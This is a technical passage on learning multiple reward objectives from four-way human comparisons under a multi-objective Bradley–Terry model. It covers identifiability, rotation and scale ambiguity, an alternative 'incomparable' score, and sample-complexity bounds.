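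**Model C** has a convex loss but cannot represent conflict. No model that meets the basic requirements for two or more objectives can have a convex loss for all four answers, but a softmax always has one if its scores are linear in $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The distance, which is the score for "incomparable", is the only nonlinear score in Model A. Its best linear approximation over a cube centred on zero is a constant, because the distance is the same for $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and $-\boldsymbol{\delta}$. "Indifferent" already has a constant score, so with this approximation the model can no longer distinguish it from "incomparable". Bianconi drops "indifferent" and mentions dropping "incomparable" or merging the two as alternatives.

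What remains is

$$f(\parallel \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) = \frac{e^{K}}{e^{s} + e^{-s} + e^{K}},$$

which is Davidson's formula for a tie, applied to the aggregate utility and with a different label. (Bianconi equates Model C with Rao and Kupper's threshold model, but the formula has Davidson's form.)

The same formula can describe answers with different meanings. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) applies a model class that includes Davidson's model to data in which a feature favours one item, favours the other, or is not cited. According to the paper, a tie traditionally means that the items are nearly equal, whereas an uncited feature may not be salient.

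Model C gives the pairs (0, 0), (2, −2) and (100, −100) the same probabilities because each sums to zero. With three objectives, it predicts a clear win for the first trajectory from (100, 100, −100). Any two reward matrices with the same column totals also give the same probabilities for every pair, so Model C cannot learn separate objectives.

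## Which parts of the reward vector can the answers reveal?

Model C is an extreme case of a problem that more data cannot solve. Two parameter settings are observationally equivalent if they produce the same answer probabilities for every pair, so even unlimited comparisons cannot distinguish them. A reward is partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of equivalent candidates but not to a single one. How much this matters depends on what the candidates have in common.

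### With a single reward

Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of a return, and they leave even more freedom in the rewards for individual steps. Suppose every trip starts and ends on a side street. If we add 5 to the reward for joining a motorway and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving it, every trip keeps the same return, so comparisons of whole trips cannot reveal the change. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds $\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Along a trajectory, these terms cancel except for the values of $\Phi$ at the first and last states.

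If Bradley–Terry judges compare all possible trajectories an unlimited number of times, their answers determine a single reward almost completely, except for its values on steps that can never occur. All the rewards that fit the answers rank policies in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

Identifiability also depends on how people choose their answers. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare two accounts of what people judge in a short clip. In the usual account, people judge the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip. In their alternative, people judge regret, which is how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. They call an account identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length determine which policies are optimal. This standard is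 lenient because it does not require recovering the reward itself.

In several situations, comparisons based on partial return, the sum of rewards in a clip, don't reveal enough to identify the best policy. Suppose a car loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the comparisons do not change. But the car now gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is never to arrive. Adding a constant is certain to leave the best policy unchanged only when all complete trips have the same number of steps, as in the setting of Drago and colleagues.

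Partial return also fails if the judge makes no mistakes, because error-free answers do not show how large the gaps between returns are. In one example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal chance. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. If the judge makes errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate distinguishes the two cases in principle, but few datasets are large enough to show the difference, since the judge would wrongly pick the safe outcome over the prize only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9.

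Regret has neither problem. A clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the clips that no other clip beats reveal the optimal actions in each state. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return but also the higher regret. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about clips of a delivery game, and regret predicted these better than partial return did. They left out the "can't tell" answers, though they remark that one might try to extract information from them.

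The MOBT model keeps the partial-return assumption, with one return per objective. Drago and colleagues work out what its four answers leave open.

### Reading the parameters off the odds

With unlimited data, the learner knows all four probabilities for every pair that the expert sees. Let $\mathbf{x} = \phi(\tau) - \phi(\tau')$ be the feature difference of a pair, so that $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}$, and let $\mathbf{m}$ be the list of column totals of $\mathbf{M}$. In a softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their scores. The scores for the two preferences are $\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x}/2$ and its negative, which gives

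$$\log\frac{P(\succ)}{P(\prec)} = \mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x}, \qquad \log\frac{P(\approx)}{\sqrt{P(\succ)P(\prec)}} = \alpha, \qquad \log\frac{P(\parallel)}{\sqrt{P(\succ)P(\prec)}} = \gamma D(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}) + \beta.$$

The first equation gives the aggregate utility. In the driving example, a trip that covers 2 km more beats an otherwise identical trip at odds of 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so each kilometre adds 1 to the aggregate. Other pairs give −0.1 for each second of tailgating and −1.5 for each hard braking. These three values are the column totals of the true matrix. The second equation gives $\alpha$ directly from any pair.

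The third equation contains everything the answers reveal about the separate objectives. Its left side, $L(\mathbf{x})$, is the log-odds of "incomparable". The learner must first separate $\beta$, the expert's general tendency to decline, from the part due to conflict. Doubling a feature difference doubles the conflict part but does not change $\beta$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, a lead of 1 km gives $L = 0.35$ and a lead of 2 km gives $L = 0.71$. The extra kilometre adds 0.35, which equals the entire first value, so the learner can infer that $\beta$ is zero.

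Squaring the conflict part turns it into a quadratic formula. Let $\mathbf{C}$ be the matrix $\mathbf{M}$ with the average of each column subtracted from that column's entries. Then

$$\big(L(\mathbf{x}) - \beta\big)^2 = \mathbf{x}^\top \mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{S} = \gamma^2\,\mathbf{C}^\top\mathbf{C}.$$

The left side is known for each pair, and the right side is linear in the entries of $\mathbf{S}$, so enough pairs determine $\mathbf{S}$.

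Recovering $\mathbf{C}$ from $\mathbf{S}$ is the step that has no unique solution. Each column of $\gamma\mathbf{C}$ is a vector that describes how one feature sets the objectives against each other, and $\mathbf{S}$ contains only the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. Rotating or reflecting all the vectors together leaves these lengths and angles unchanged. We also can't determine from $\mathbf{S}$ whether the vectors are long because the objectives conflict strongly or because $\gamma$ is large.

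Drago and colleagues prove that nothing else is lost. If the expert sees a rich enough set of pairs, another matrix $\mathbf{M}'$ fits the answers equally well exactly when

$$\mathbf{M}' = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{m}^\top + c\,\mathbf{U}\mathbf{C}, \qquad \gamma' = \frac{\gamma}{c}, \qquad \alpha' = \alpha, \qquad \beta' = \beta,$$

for some number $c > 0$ and some orthogonal matrix $\mathbf{U}$ with $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and the second condition means that it leaves the diagonal in place. The answers therefore fix the aggregate utility of every trajectory, up to the constant that always escapes comparisons. They fix the conflict component only up to a scale $c$ and a transformation $\mathbf{U}$.

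### Which pairs must the expert see?

The first of the theorem's two conditions on the feature differences is that they determine $\mathbf{S}$. A symmetric $k \times k$ matrix has $k(k+1)/2$ independent entries, so this takes at least that many distinct differences, or six in the driving example. Three of them could vary one feature at a time, and the other three could vary two features together.

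Comparisons that vary one feature at a time cannot distinguish some reward matrices. In the true matrix, 10 seconds more of tailgating changes speed and safety by (0, −1). If it changed them by (−1, 0) instead, the aggregate would still fall by 1 and the two entries would be equally far apart, so the expert's answers would have the same probabilities. A pair that combines the tailgating with an extra kilometre distinguishes the two matrices. The difference is (1, −1) under the true matrix and (0, 0) under the alternative, so the expert is more likely to answer "incomparable" under the true matrix.

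The other condition is that at least one feature difference appears at two magnitudes, because $\beta$ and conflict can't be told apart when every pair differs by the same amount. If all pairs differed by exactly 1 km, an expert who often answered "incomparable" might see a conflict or might just tend to decline. Reversing the pair does not help, since −1 km has the same magnitude as 1 km. Showing the expert two trips with identical features separates the two explanations, because the conflict part is then zero under every candidate matrix.

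Some choices of features make the first condition impossible to meet. For example, if the features count the steps an agent spends in each of the 25 cells of a grid, and all trajectories have the same number of steps, then the entries of every feature difference sum to zero. Adding a constant to all 25 weights of an objective therefore doesn't change any answer. Drago and colleagues use such features in their example and accept that each objective has an arbitrary zero point. Removing one of the 25 features restores a unique scale, and the other 24 can still express the same preferences.

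The first condition requires more distinct feature differences as the number of features grows, and the 4,096 features that LLaMA 7B supplies would require about 8.4 million. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. With two objectives, the conflict part depends only on the difference between the two rows, which is a vector with $k$ entries. Once $\beta$ is known, the learner can recover this vector up to its sign from the absolute values of its dot products with $2k - 1$ feature differences in general position. For LLaMA 7B, that is 8,191 differences, although the learner would still need many answers to each pair to estimate its probabilities.

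### Two objectives: swapped labels and an unknown scale

With two objectives, every conflict component has the form $(a, -a)$, so all the arrows lie along one line. The only transformations of a line that preserve length are to leave it alone or to flip it. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the first row of $\mathbf{M}$ minus the second, the rows are

$$\frac{\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{z}}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{z}}{2}.$$

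The column totals in the driving example are (1, −0.1, −1.5), and $\mathbf{z}$ is (1, 0.1, 0.5), so the formula returns the true rows (1, 0, −0.5) and (0, −0.1, −1). The answers determine $\mathbf{z}$ only up to its sign, and changing the sign swaps the rows, so the learner recovers both objectives exactly but not which one is safety. A person can usually tell from the weights, and one extra question to the expert could settle it.

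All this assumes that $\gamma$ is known. If it isn't, the scale $c$ is free, which is a worse problem than swapped labels. Suppose the first trip is 3 units faster than the second and 1 unit less safe. The average of (3, −1) is 1, and the conflict component is (2, −2). A learner that assumes twice the true $\gamma$ halves the conflict component to (1, −1) and estimates the utility difference as (2, 0), so the first trip wrongly appears to be faster and equally safe.

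| Conflict sensitivity the learner assumes | Learned difference (speed, safety) | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | (5, −3) | A sharper conflict |
| The true value | (3, −1) | The true conflict |
| Twice the true value | (2, 0) | First trip is faster and equally safe |
| Four times the true value | (1.5, 0.5) | First trip is better on both |

All four rows predict the same answers. If the true $\gamma$ is 0.15, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the expert answers "first is better" 37% of the time, "second is better" 5%, "indifferent" 37% and "incomparable" 21%. The model's requirements allow all four rows, since each assumed $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 0.707.

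The error mixes the objectives. The learned first objective is

$$\frac{1+c}{2} \times \text{speed} + \frac{1-c}{2} \times \text{safety},$$

so at $c = 0.5$, "speed" is three quarters speed and one quarter safety. A learner that assumes too small a $\gamma$ makes the opposite mistake. At $c = 2$ its first objective is 1.5 times speed minus half of safety, and a true difference of (2, 0) becomes (3, −1), so the learner sees a conflict where there is none.

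Drago and colleagues assume that an upper bound on the true $\gamma$ is available and choose a value at least as large as the true one. This keeps $c$ at most 1, which hides conflicts rather than creating false ones, and their guarantees about policies require $c \le 1$. With two objectives, if the expert satisfies the dominance requirement, $\gamma$ is at most 0.707. But the true $\gamma$ could be anywhere between zero and that bound, so $c$ could be arbitrarily small. With three objectives, the same requirement restricts $\gamma$ to between 0.306 and 0.612, so any two acceptable values differ by a factor of less than two.

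### Three objectives: dominance and conflict look the same

If comfort is added as a third objective and the learner is told the true $\gamma$, the conflict components lie in a plane, and the learner can rotate them by any angle without changing any probability. A rotation of 120 degrees only relabels the objectives, but other angles produce new objectives.

For instance, a half-turn about the diagonal subtracts each entry of a utility difference from two thirds of the entries' sum. It turns (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2), which has the same sum and the same distance from the diagonal. A trip that was faster and equally safe and comfortable becomes slower but safer and more comfortable, so the objectives now conflict.

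The half-turn produces a second matrix that reinterprets every pair in this way and fits the whole dataset as well as the true matrix does. Its first row is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3} \times \text{speed} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{safety} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{comfort}.$$

An engineer who labelled this row "speed" would be penalising speed. The engineer might catch this mistake by looking at the weights, but smaller rotations produce plausible mixtures that are harder to spot.

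With $d$ objectives, the number of independent angles left free is generally $(d-1)(d-2)/2$, if the features are varied enough for the conflict components to fill the space. That is 1 for three objectives, 3 for four and 36 for ten.

The answers still classify some pairs correctly when $\gamma$ is known. A lemma that Drago and colleagues use for their policy guarantees implies two thresholds on the ratio of the distance $D$ to the size of the sum $|s|$. If the ratio is at most $1/\sqrt{d(d-1)}$, one trajectory dominates under every equivalent matrix. If it is above $\sqrt{(d-1)/d}$, the objectives conflict under every equivalent matrix. Between the thresholds, one trajectory dominates under some equivalent matrices and the objectives conflict under others.

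| Number of objectives | Certain dominance up to | Certain conflict above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

For (2, 1, 1) the ratio is 0.20, so the learner can be sure that the first trip dominates even though it cannot tell which objective has the larger lead. For (3, 0, 0) the ratio is 0.82, right at the upper threshold, and the learner cannot be sure. With two objectives the thresholds coincide, so swapping the labels never changes the conclusion about dominance. With ten objectives, the learner can determine dominance from the answers only when the leads are nearly equal across the objectives.

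### Is the limit in the answers or in the model?

Drago and colleagues conjecture that having only four possible answers intrinsically limits the number of objectives $d$ for which the learner can recover the rewards satisfactorily, for example up to relabelling. Two possible answers are enough to identify a single reward up to a constant, and they reason that four should identify more objectives, but not arbitrarily many. As further support, they note that their model can satisfy dominance compliance only for two or three objectives.

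The MOBT model loses information because its formula reduces the $d$ entries of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to their sum and the vector's distance from the diagonal, and rotating $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ about the diagonal changes neither. The number of possible answers does not by itself impose this limit. Each pair supplies only three independent probabilities, because the four must sum to one, but the learner can collect probabilities from as many pairs as it likes. Another formula for the same four answers might therefore retain more information.

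One way to test the conjecture is to keep the other three scores and change the one for "incomparable". The argument that follows is a derivation made here, not a published result. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}^+$ be the list of the first trajectory's leads, with zeros where it does not lead, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}^-$ be the list of the second trajectory's leads. The new score is

$$h_\parallel = \gamma \min\big(\|\boldsymbol{\delta}^+\|_2,\ \|\boldsymbol{\delta}^-\|_2\big) + \beta.$$

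For (3, −1), the first trajectory's leads are (3, 0) and the second's are (0, 1). Their lengths are 3 and 1, so the score is $\gamma + \beta$. For (3, 0, 0), the second trajectory leads on no objective, so the score is $\beta$. The score rises above $\beta$ only if each trajectory leads on at least one objective.

With $\alpha > 0 \ge \beta$ as before, the new model meets every requirement from the previous section:

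- **One trajectory wins by the same large amount on every objective.** The score for "incomparable" stays at $\beta$ while the score for the winner grows without limit.
- **The trajectories are equally good.** The scores are 0, 0, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so "indifferent" is the most likely answer.
- **Symmetry.** Reversing the pair exchanges $\boldsymbol{\delta}^+$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}^-$, which does not affect the smaller of their lengths.
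- **Dominance compliance.** If the first trajectory dominates, "incomparable" scores $\beta$, which is at most zero, and "first is better" scores $s/2$, which is positive. This holds for any $\gamma$ and any number of objectives.

The mixed directions set a lower limit on $\gamma$. Suppose the trajectory that wins on fewer objectives wins on $n$ of them, and every lead has size $x$. The score for "incomparable" grows at the rate $\gamma\sqrt{n}$, and the better preference score grows at the rate $(d - 2n)/2$. A larger $n$ raises the first rate and lowers the second, so the hardest case is $n = 1$, which requires

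$$\gamma > \frac{d-2}{2}.$$

Any positive $\gamma$ works with two objectives, but $\gamma$ must exceed 0.5 with three. Because $\gamma$ has no upper limit, the two requirements that conflict in the MOBT model with four or more objectives are compatible here.

The new model also distinguishes the two cases that the half-turn made indistinguishable. With three objectives, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the expert answers "incomparable" 12% of the time for (3, 0, 0) and 27% of the time for (−1, 2, 2). In the MOBT model with $\gamma = 0.5$, the expert gives that answer 31% of the time in both cases.

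### Recovering the whole matrix

Separating one example does not prove that the answers identify $\mathbf{M}$. To prove that they do, assume that the expert sees feature differences in every direction and that the objectives are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence requires at least as many features as objectives. The learner can then proceed as follows.

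1. The odds between the preferences give the column totals $\mathbf{m}$, and the odds of "indifferent" give $\alpha$, exactly as in the MOBT model.
2. The lowest value of $L(\mathbf{x})$ is $\beta$. The learner is sure to observe it, because with independent objectives some feature difference improves all of them at once.
3. The feature differences with $L(\mathbf{x}) = \beta$ are those for which one trajectory is at least as good on every objective. The sign of the aggregate shows which trajectory that is. The learner therefore knows the whole region in which the first trajectory is at least as good on everything, $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x} \ge \mathbf{0}$.
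4. This region has $d$ flat faces, one for each objective. On each face, the first trajectory's lead on that objective is zero, so the line at right angles to the face gives the direction of the corresponding row of $\mathbf{M}$.
5. The rows must add up to $\mathbf{m}$. Because their directions are independent, only one set of lengths achieves this.
6. Any pair in conflict then gives $\gamma$, since every other quantity in its score is known.

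The order of the faces is arbitrary, so $\mathbf{M}$ is fixed, including its rotation and scale, up to relabelling the objectives. No false matrix with linearly dependent rows can fit the answers either, because its region would not have the same $d$ faces.

In the driving example, suppose the first trip has one fewer hard braking than the second and is otherwise the same, which gives a difference of (0.5, 1). Shortening the first trip by up to half a kilometre leaves it ahead or tied on both objectives, and $L$ does not change. If it is shortened further, it is slower than the second trip, and $L$ starts to rise. The learner can infer that, on one objective, losing half a kilometre counts as much as one extra hard braking.

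Next, we restore the distance and add tailgating to the first trip instead. $L$ starts to rise after 10 seconds, so on some objective 10 seconds of tailgating is as bad as one hard braking. Further pairs show that tailgating does not move the first boundary and distance does not move the second. The rows must therefore be multiples of (1, 0, −0.5) and (0, −0.1, −1). Since the column totals are (1, −0.1, −1.5), both multiples must be 1.

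Step 4 relies on the assumption of independence because it cannot find an objective that adds no face to the region, such as a third objective that is a weighted average of speed and safety.

Bianconi's Model B appears to pass the same test. The learner knows the aggregate, so it can recover the product of $e^{\delta_i} + e^{-\delta_i}$ over the objectives from the model's weight for "incomparable". For large differences, the logarithm of this product is close to $\sum_i |\delta_i|$, which bends wherever one of the $\delta_i$ changes sign. The bends determine the rows up to their signs, and if the objectives are independent, the column totals determine the signs. For example, the MOBT model cannot distinguish the pairs (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2), but Model B gives them "incomparable" weights of 60 and 155.

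So the conjecture is false if it means that four answers can never identify more than a fixed number of objectives, even with unlimited data. It could still hold in a weaker sense, for instance if the number of comparisons needed grows so fast with $d$ that no expert could supply them. The rotations in the theorem result from measuring conflict by distance from the diagonal.

### Which formula do experts follow?

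The new model's extra information comes from an assumption about the expert. If real experts decline according to the distance from the diagonal, their answers fit many matrices equally well. A learner that assumes the new score could still return one of these matrices, or one that fits none of the expert's objectives, with no sign of error. A model that identifies more is therefore better only if it also describes the expert's behaviour.

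The two formulas make different predictions for lopsided trade-offs. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the MOBT model gives "incomparable" a 35% chance for (10, −1), as in the previous section. With $\gamma = 0.707$, the new model matches the MOBT model on the even trade-off (10, −10), but for (10, −1) it gives "incomparable" a 2% chance and "first is better" a 95% chance. The models also differ on clean wins. The new model gives the same probabilities for (5, 5) and (10, 0), while the MOBT model gives "incomparable" a chance of under 1% for (5, 5) and 19% for (10, 0).

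Researchers could compare the formulas without knowing $\mathbf{M}$ by gradually changing one feature of a trip and estimating $L$ at each step. For example, they could vary the length of the earlier trip with one fewer hard braking. In the MOBT model, $L$ is lowest when this trip is half a kilometre longer than the other, where its leads on speed and safety are equal, and rises in a straight line on both sides. In the new model, $L$ is flat at all lengths above the point where the trip starts to lose on speed, and rises only below it. A V shape would therefore favour the distance from the diagonal, while a flat stretch would favour a score based on which objectives each trip wins.

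The new score also makes fitting harder. In the MOBT model, the loss is convex for three of the four answers because the distance from the diagonal is convex. The new score instead uses the smaller of two lengths, which is not convex. That length is zero at (10, 0) and (0, −10) but 5 at their midpoint, (5, −5). The loss can therefore be non-convex for any of the four answers, which gives a descent algorithm more ways to stop at a poor solution.

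## How many comparisons are needed?

The identifiability results assume unlimited answers. From $N$ answers, the learner can only estimate the answer probabilities, and its errors carry over to the reward matrix. Drago and colleagues first bound the error in the probabilities, then work out how it affects the parameters.

The first error is measured by KL divergence. For one pair of trajectories, this is the average of $\log(f^*/\hat f)$ over the expert's answers, where $f^*$ is the true probability of the expert's answer and $\hat f$ is the learned probability. The total error averages this over the pairs shown to the expert, so it can be small even if $\hat f$ is inaccurate for trajectories unlike those in the data.

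Suppose a learner wrongly rates the two trips in the (2, −2) pair as equally good. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the expert answers "incomparable" 47% of the time, but the learner predicts 17%. The KL divergence for this pair is 0.22 nats, so each answer typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by $e^{0.22}$, or 1.25. About 14 answers to this pair bring the odds to 20 to 1. Detecting a conflict can therefore take few answers, although the general guarantee requires far more.

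### A bound on the error in the probabilities

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the best-fitting parameters satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \tilde{O}\left(\frac{k\,d^{3/2}\,\Lambda R}{\sqrt{N}}\,\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

- $d$ is the number of objectives and $k$ the number of features.
- $R$ limits the size of every parameter. The entries of $\mathbf{M}$ lie between $-R$ and $R$, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are no larger than $R$ in size.
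- $\Lambda$ is the greatest possible length of the feature difference between two trajectories.
- $\delta$, not in bold, is the probability that the guarantee fails. It has nothing to do with the utility difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}$.
- $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The learner needs about four times as many answers to halve this bound. Doubling the number of features also quadruples the number of answers needed, and going from two objectives to three multiplies it by 3.4.

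The guarantee requires independently drawn pairs, an expert who follows the MOBT model, and a learner that finds the lowest possible loss. (A learner that stops at a local minimum may have a further error that more data do not remove.)

### Where the bound comes from

The proof uses the fact that KL divergence equals excess loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the expected negative log-likelihood of a new answer under parameters $\theta$. Subtracting the loss of the true parameters $\theta^*$ leaves the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities:

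$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The learner can compute only the average loss on its $N$ answers, not the expected loss $\mathcal{L}$. It chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss, so their excess loss is at most twice the largest gap between average and expected loss over all allowed parameters.

Two properties of the loss keep this gap small. First, the loss on any answer lies between 0 and

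$$\varsigma = \log 4 + dR\Lambda\sqrt{k},$$

because all four scores lie within $dR\Lambda\sqrt{k}/2$ of zero. Second, moving the parameters by a small distance changes the loss by at most $L$ times that distance, where

$$L = 2 + \Lambda\left(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{d-1}} + 2R\sqrt{dk}\right).$$

For parameters fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap. The average of $N$ independent losses between 0 and $\varsigma$ misses its expected value by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2Nt^2/\varsigma^2}$. But the learner chooses its parameters after seeing the answers, so the limit has to hold for all parameters at once. The proof therefore lays a fine grid over the $q = dk + 3$ parameters and adds up the failure probabilities of all the grid points, a step known as a union bound. The second property covers the parameters between grid points. The grid is enormous, but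 only the logarithm of its size enters the result:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{2\varsigma}{\sqrt{N}}\,\sqrt{\log\tfrac{4}{\delta} + q\,\log\left(1 + 4LR\sqrt{qN}\right)}.$$

The factor $\varsigma$ contributes $d\sqrt{k}$ and the number of parameters contributes $\sqrt{dk}$, which together give $d^{3/2}k$.

The theorem is stated for two or more objectives, but its two supporting lemmas assume two or three objectives and a $\gamma$ no higher than the dominance limit. With four or more objectives, $\gamma$ must be at or above that limit, and the score for "incomparable" can exceed the range the lemmas allow. The same method would still work, with larger constants.

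If the expert is outside the MOBT family, the KL divergence is still at most that of the closest MOBT model plus the same bound. Suppose an expert who sees two identical trips answers "first is better" 30% of the time, "second is better" 10%, "indifferent" 50% and "incomparable" 10%. The MOBT model must give both preferences the same probability, so its closest fit is 20% each. This leaves an error of 0.05 nats on such pairs, however many answers the learner collects.

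### What the bound says about 5,000 answers

Drago and colleagues tested their method in a small simulation where an agent takes 20 steps on a 5-by-5 grid. One objective rewards reaching a target cell and the other rewards being near the top row. The features are the 25 visit counts mentioned earlier, and a simulated expert makes 5,000 comparisons.

All the true parameters are at most 1 in size, so $R = 1$. Two trajectories differ most when one spends all 20 steps in one cell and the other spends all 20 in another, so $\Lambda = 20\sqrt{2}$, or about 28. These values give $\varsigma = 284$ and $L = 482$. With a failure probability of 5%, the explicit bound on the KL divergence is 218 nats.

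A learner that ignores the data and gives each of the four possible answers a probability of 25% has a KL divergence of at most $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. The bound is therefore uninformative at 5,000 answers, and it falls below 1.39 nats only at about 170 million. At four seconds per pair, roughly what raters took in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, an expert would need more than 21 years without a break to give that many answers. Guaranteeing a KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats requires about 37 billion.

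Part of the problem is that the general formula overestimates the range of the scores. Two trajectories of 20 steps differ by at most 40 visits in total, so with entries of $\mathbf{M}$ between −1 and 1, their utilities differ by at most 40 on each objective. The scores therefore span at most 80, whereas the formula allows 283. With the smaller span, the same proof gives a bound of 62 nats at 5,000 answers, and it takes 13 million answers for the bound to fall below 1.39 nats.

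### Can the rate be improved?

If the expert follows the model, the true rate is almost certainly faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$. Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary over the whole range $\varsigma$. But parameters close to the true ones give nearly the same loss on every answer, so the difference between their losses varies much less.

A standard argument, which Drago and colleagues do not use, uses this. Let $H^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the true and the learned probabilities, which is the expected sum of $(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{\hat f})^2$ over the four answers. For fixed parameters, the square root of the likelihood ratio against the truth has expected value $1 - H^2/2$ on one answer, and so at most $e^{-NH^2/2}$ on $N$ answers. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the wrong parameters fit the data at least as well as the true ones is also at most $e^{-NH^2/2}$.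 Parameters with $H^2$ well above $1/N$ are therefore unlikely to fit best.

The same grid and union bound extend this to all parameters. Since the loss is bounded, $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le (2 + \varsigma)H^2$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{2(2+\varsigma)}{N}\left[(dk+3)\log\left(1 + RL\sqrt{dk+3}\,N\right) + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right].$$

Apart from the logarithm, the bound now falls as $1/N$.

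| Argument, applied to the grid task | Bound at 5,000 answers | Answers needed to get below 1.39 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound | 218 nats | 170 million |
| Published proof with the smaller span of scores | 62 nats | 13 million |
| $1/N$ argument | 102 nats | 470,000 |
| $1/N$ argument with the smaller span | 30 nats | 130,000 |

Even the last row is pessimistic. When a smooth model is correct and the data are plentiful, the KL divergence is usually about the number of identifiable parameters divided by $2N$. The grid task has 50 such parameters if $\gamma$ is known, which suggests about 0.005 nats at 5,000 answers. This large-sample approximation isn't guaranteed to hold, but it is probably a better guide for planning a study.

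Drago and colleagues give no lower bound on the number of answers, but a simple one can be derived. $N$ answers cannot reliably separate two models whose KL divergence is well below $1/N$, so no method can improve on the $1/N$ rate in general. It is still unknown how the best possible constant depends on $d$, $k$ and the span of the scores. The argument for the $1/N$ rate assumes that the expert follows the model exactly, and the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate may be the right one for an expert who does not.

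### From probabilities to the reward matrix

A small error in the probabilities can correspond to a larger error in the parameters. When two trips are identical, misjudging $\alpha$ by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.00125 nats, and misjudging it by 0.2 produces 0.005. Doubling the parameter error quadruples the divergence, so a bound on the divergence gives a bound on the parameter error that is proportional to its square root. If the divergence falls as $N^{-1/2}$, the parameter error falls as $N^{-1/4}$, and halving the parameter error takes sixteen times as many answers.

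Drago and colleagues obtain this rate. They call several steps of their proof loose and suggest that analyzing the parameters directly could improve it. Combining their conversion with the $1/N$ argument above already gives a rate of $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes four times as many answers.

The conversion also depends on which pairs the expert sees. The earlier conditions for identifiability only asked whether certain feature differences appear at all. With limited data, it matters how often they appear and how large they are, and three numbers describe this:

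- $p_0$ is the share of pairs with identical features;
- $\lambda_2$ is the smallest average squared feature difference in any direction;
- $\lambda_4$ measures how well the pairs determine the matrix $\mathbf{S}$, which contains what the answers reveal about conflict.

If the KL divergence limits the error in $\alpha$ to $\chi$, the proof limits the errors in $\beta$ and in the column totals $\mathbf{m}$ to

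$$|\hat\beta - \beta^*| \le \frac{\chi}{\sqrt{p_0}}, \qquad \|\hat{\mathbf{m}} - \mathbf{m}^*\|_2 \le \frac{\chi}{\sqrt{\lambda_2}}.$$

If the two trips are identical in 5% of the pairs, the limit for $\beta$ is 4.5 times the limit for $\alpha$. If the two trips differ by one hard braking in 1% of the pairs and have the same number in the rest, $\lambda_2$ is at most 0.01, and the limit for the column totals is at least ten times the limit for $\alpha$.

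The error in $\mathbf{S}$ is at most

$$2dR\Lambda\,\chi\sqrt{\frac{k}{(d-1)\,p_0\,\lambda_4}}.$$

The proof gets from $\mathbf{S}$ to the conflict component of $\mathbf{M}$ by dividing this error by a number proportional to $\sigma_{\min}$, the strength of the true conflict in its weakest direction. Suppose a passenger cares about speed, safety and comfort, but safety and comfort almost always rise and fall together. The conflict between safety and comfort is then weak and hard to recover, even though the conflict between speed and the other two is easy to measure. Even when the conflict is strong, the learned matrix only approaches the set of matrices equivalent to the true one.

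The size of $\chi$ depends on the rarest answer. If some answer almost never occurs on some pair, large changes in its score barely affect the KL divergence. In the grid task, one trajectory can go straight to the target and stay there for 17 steps while another stays on the bottom row and never reaches it. The expert then prefers the second with probability of about 7 in a billion. Because the proof uses this probability for all pairs, it guarantees $\alpha$ to within 0.1 only when the KL divergence is below about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ nats. Under the published bound, that takes about $10^{36}$ answers.

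We could estimate $\alpha$ with a standard error of 0.1 by asking the expert to compare two identical trips about 500 times and counting how often they say "indifferent" rather than stating a preference.

### How much harder is this than learning one reward?

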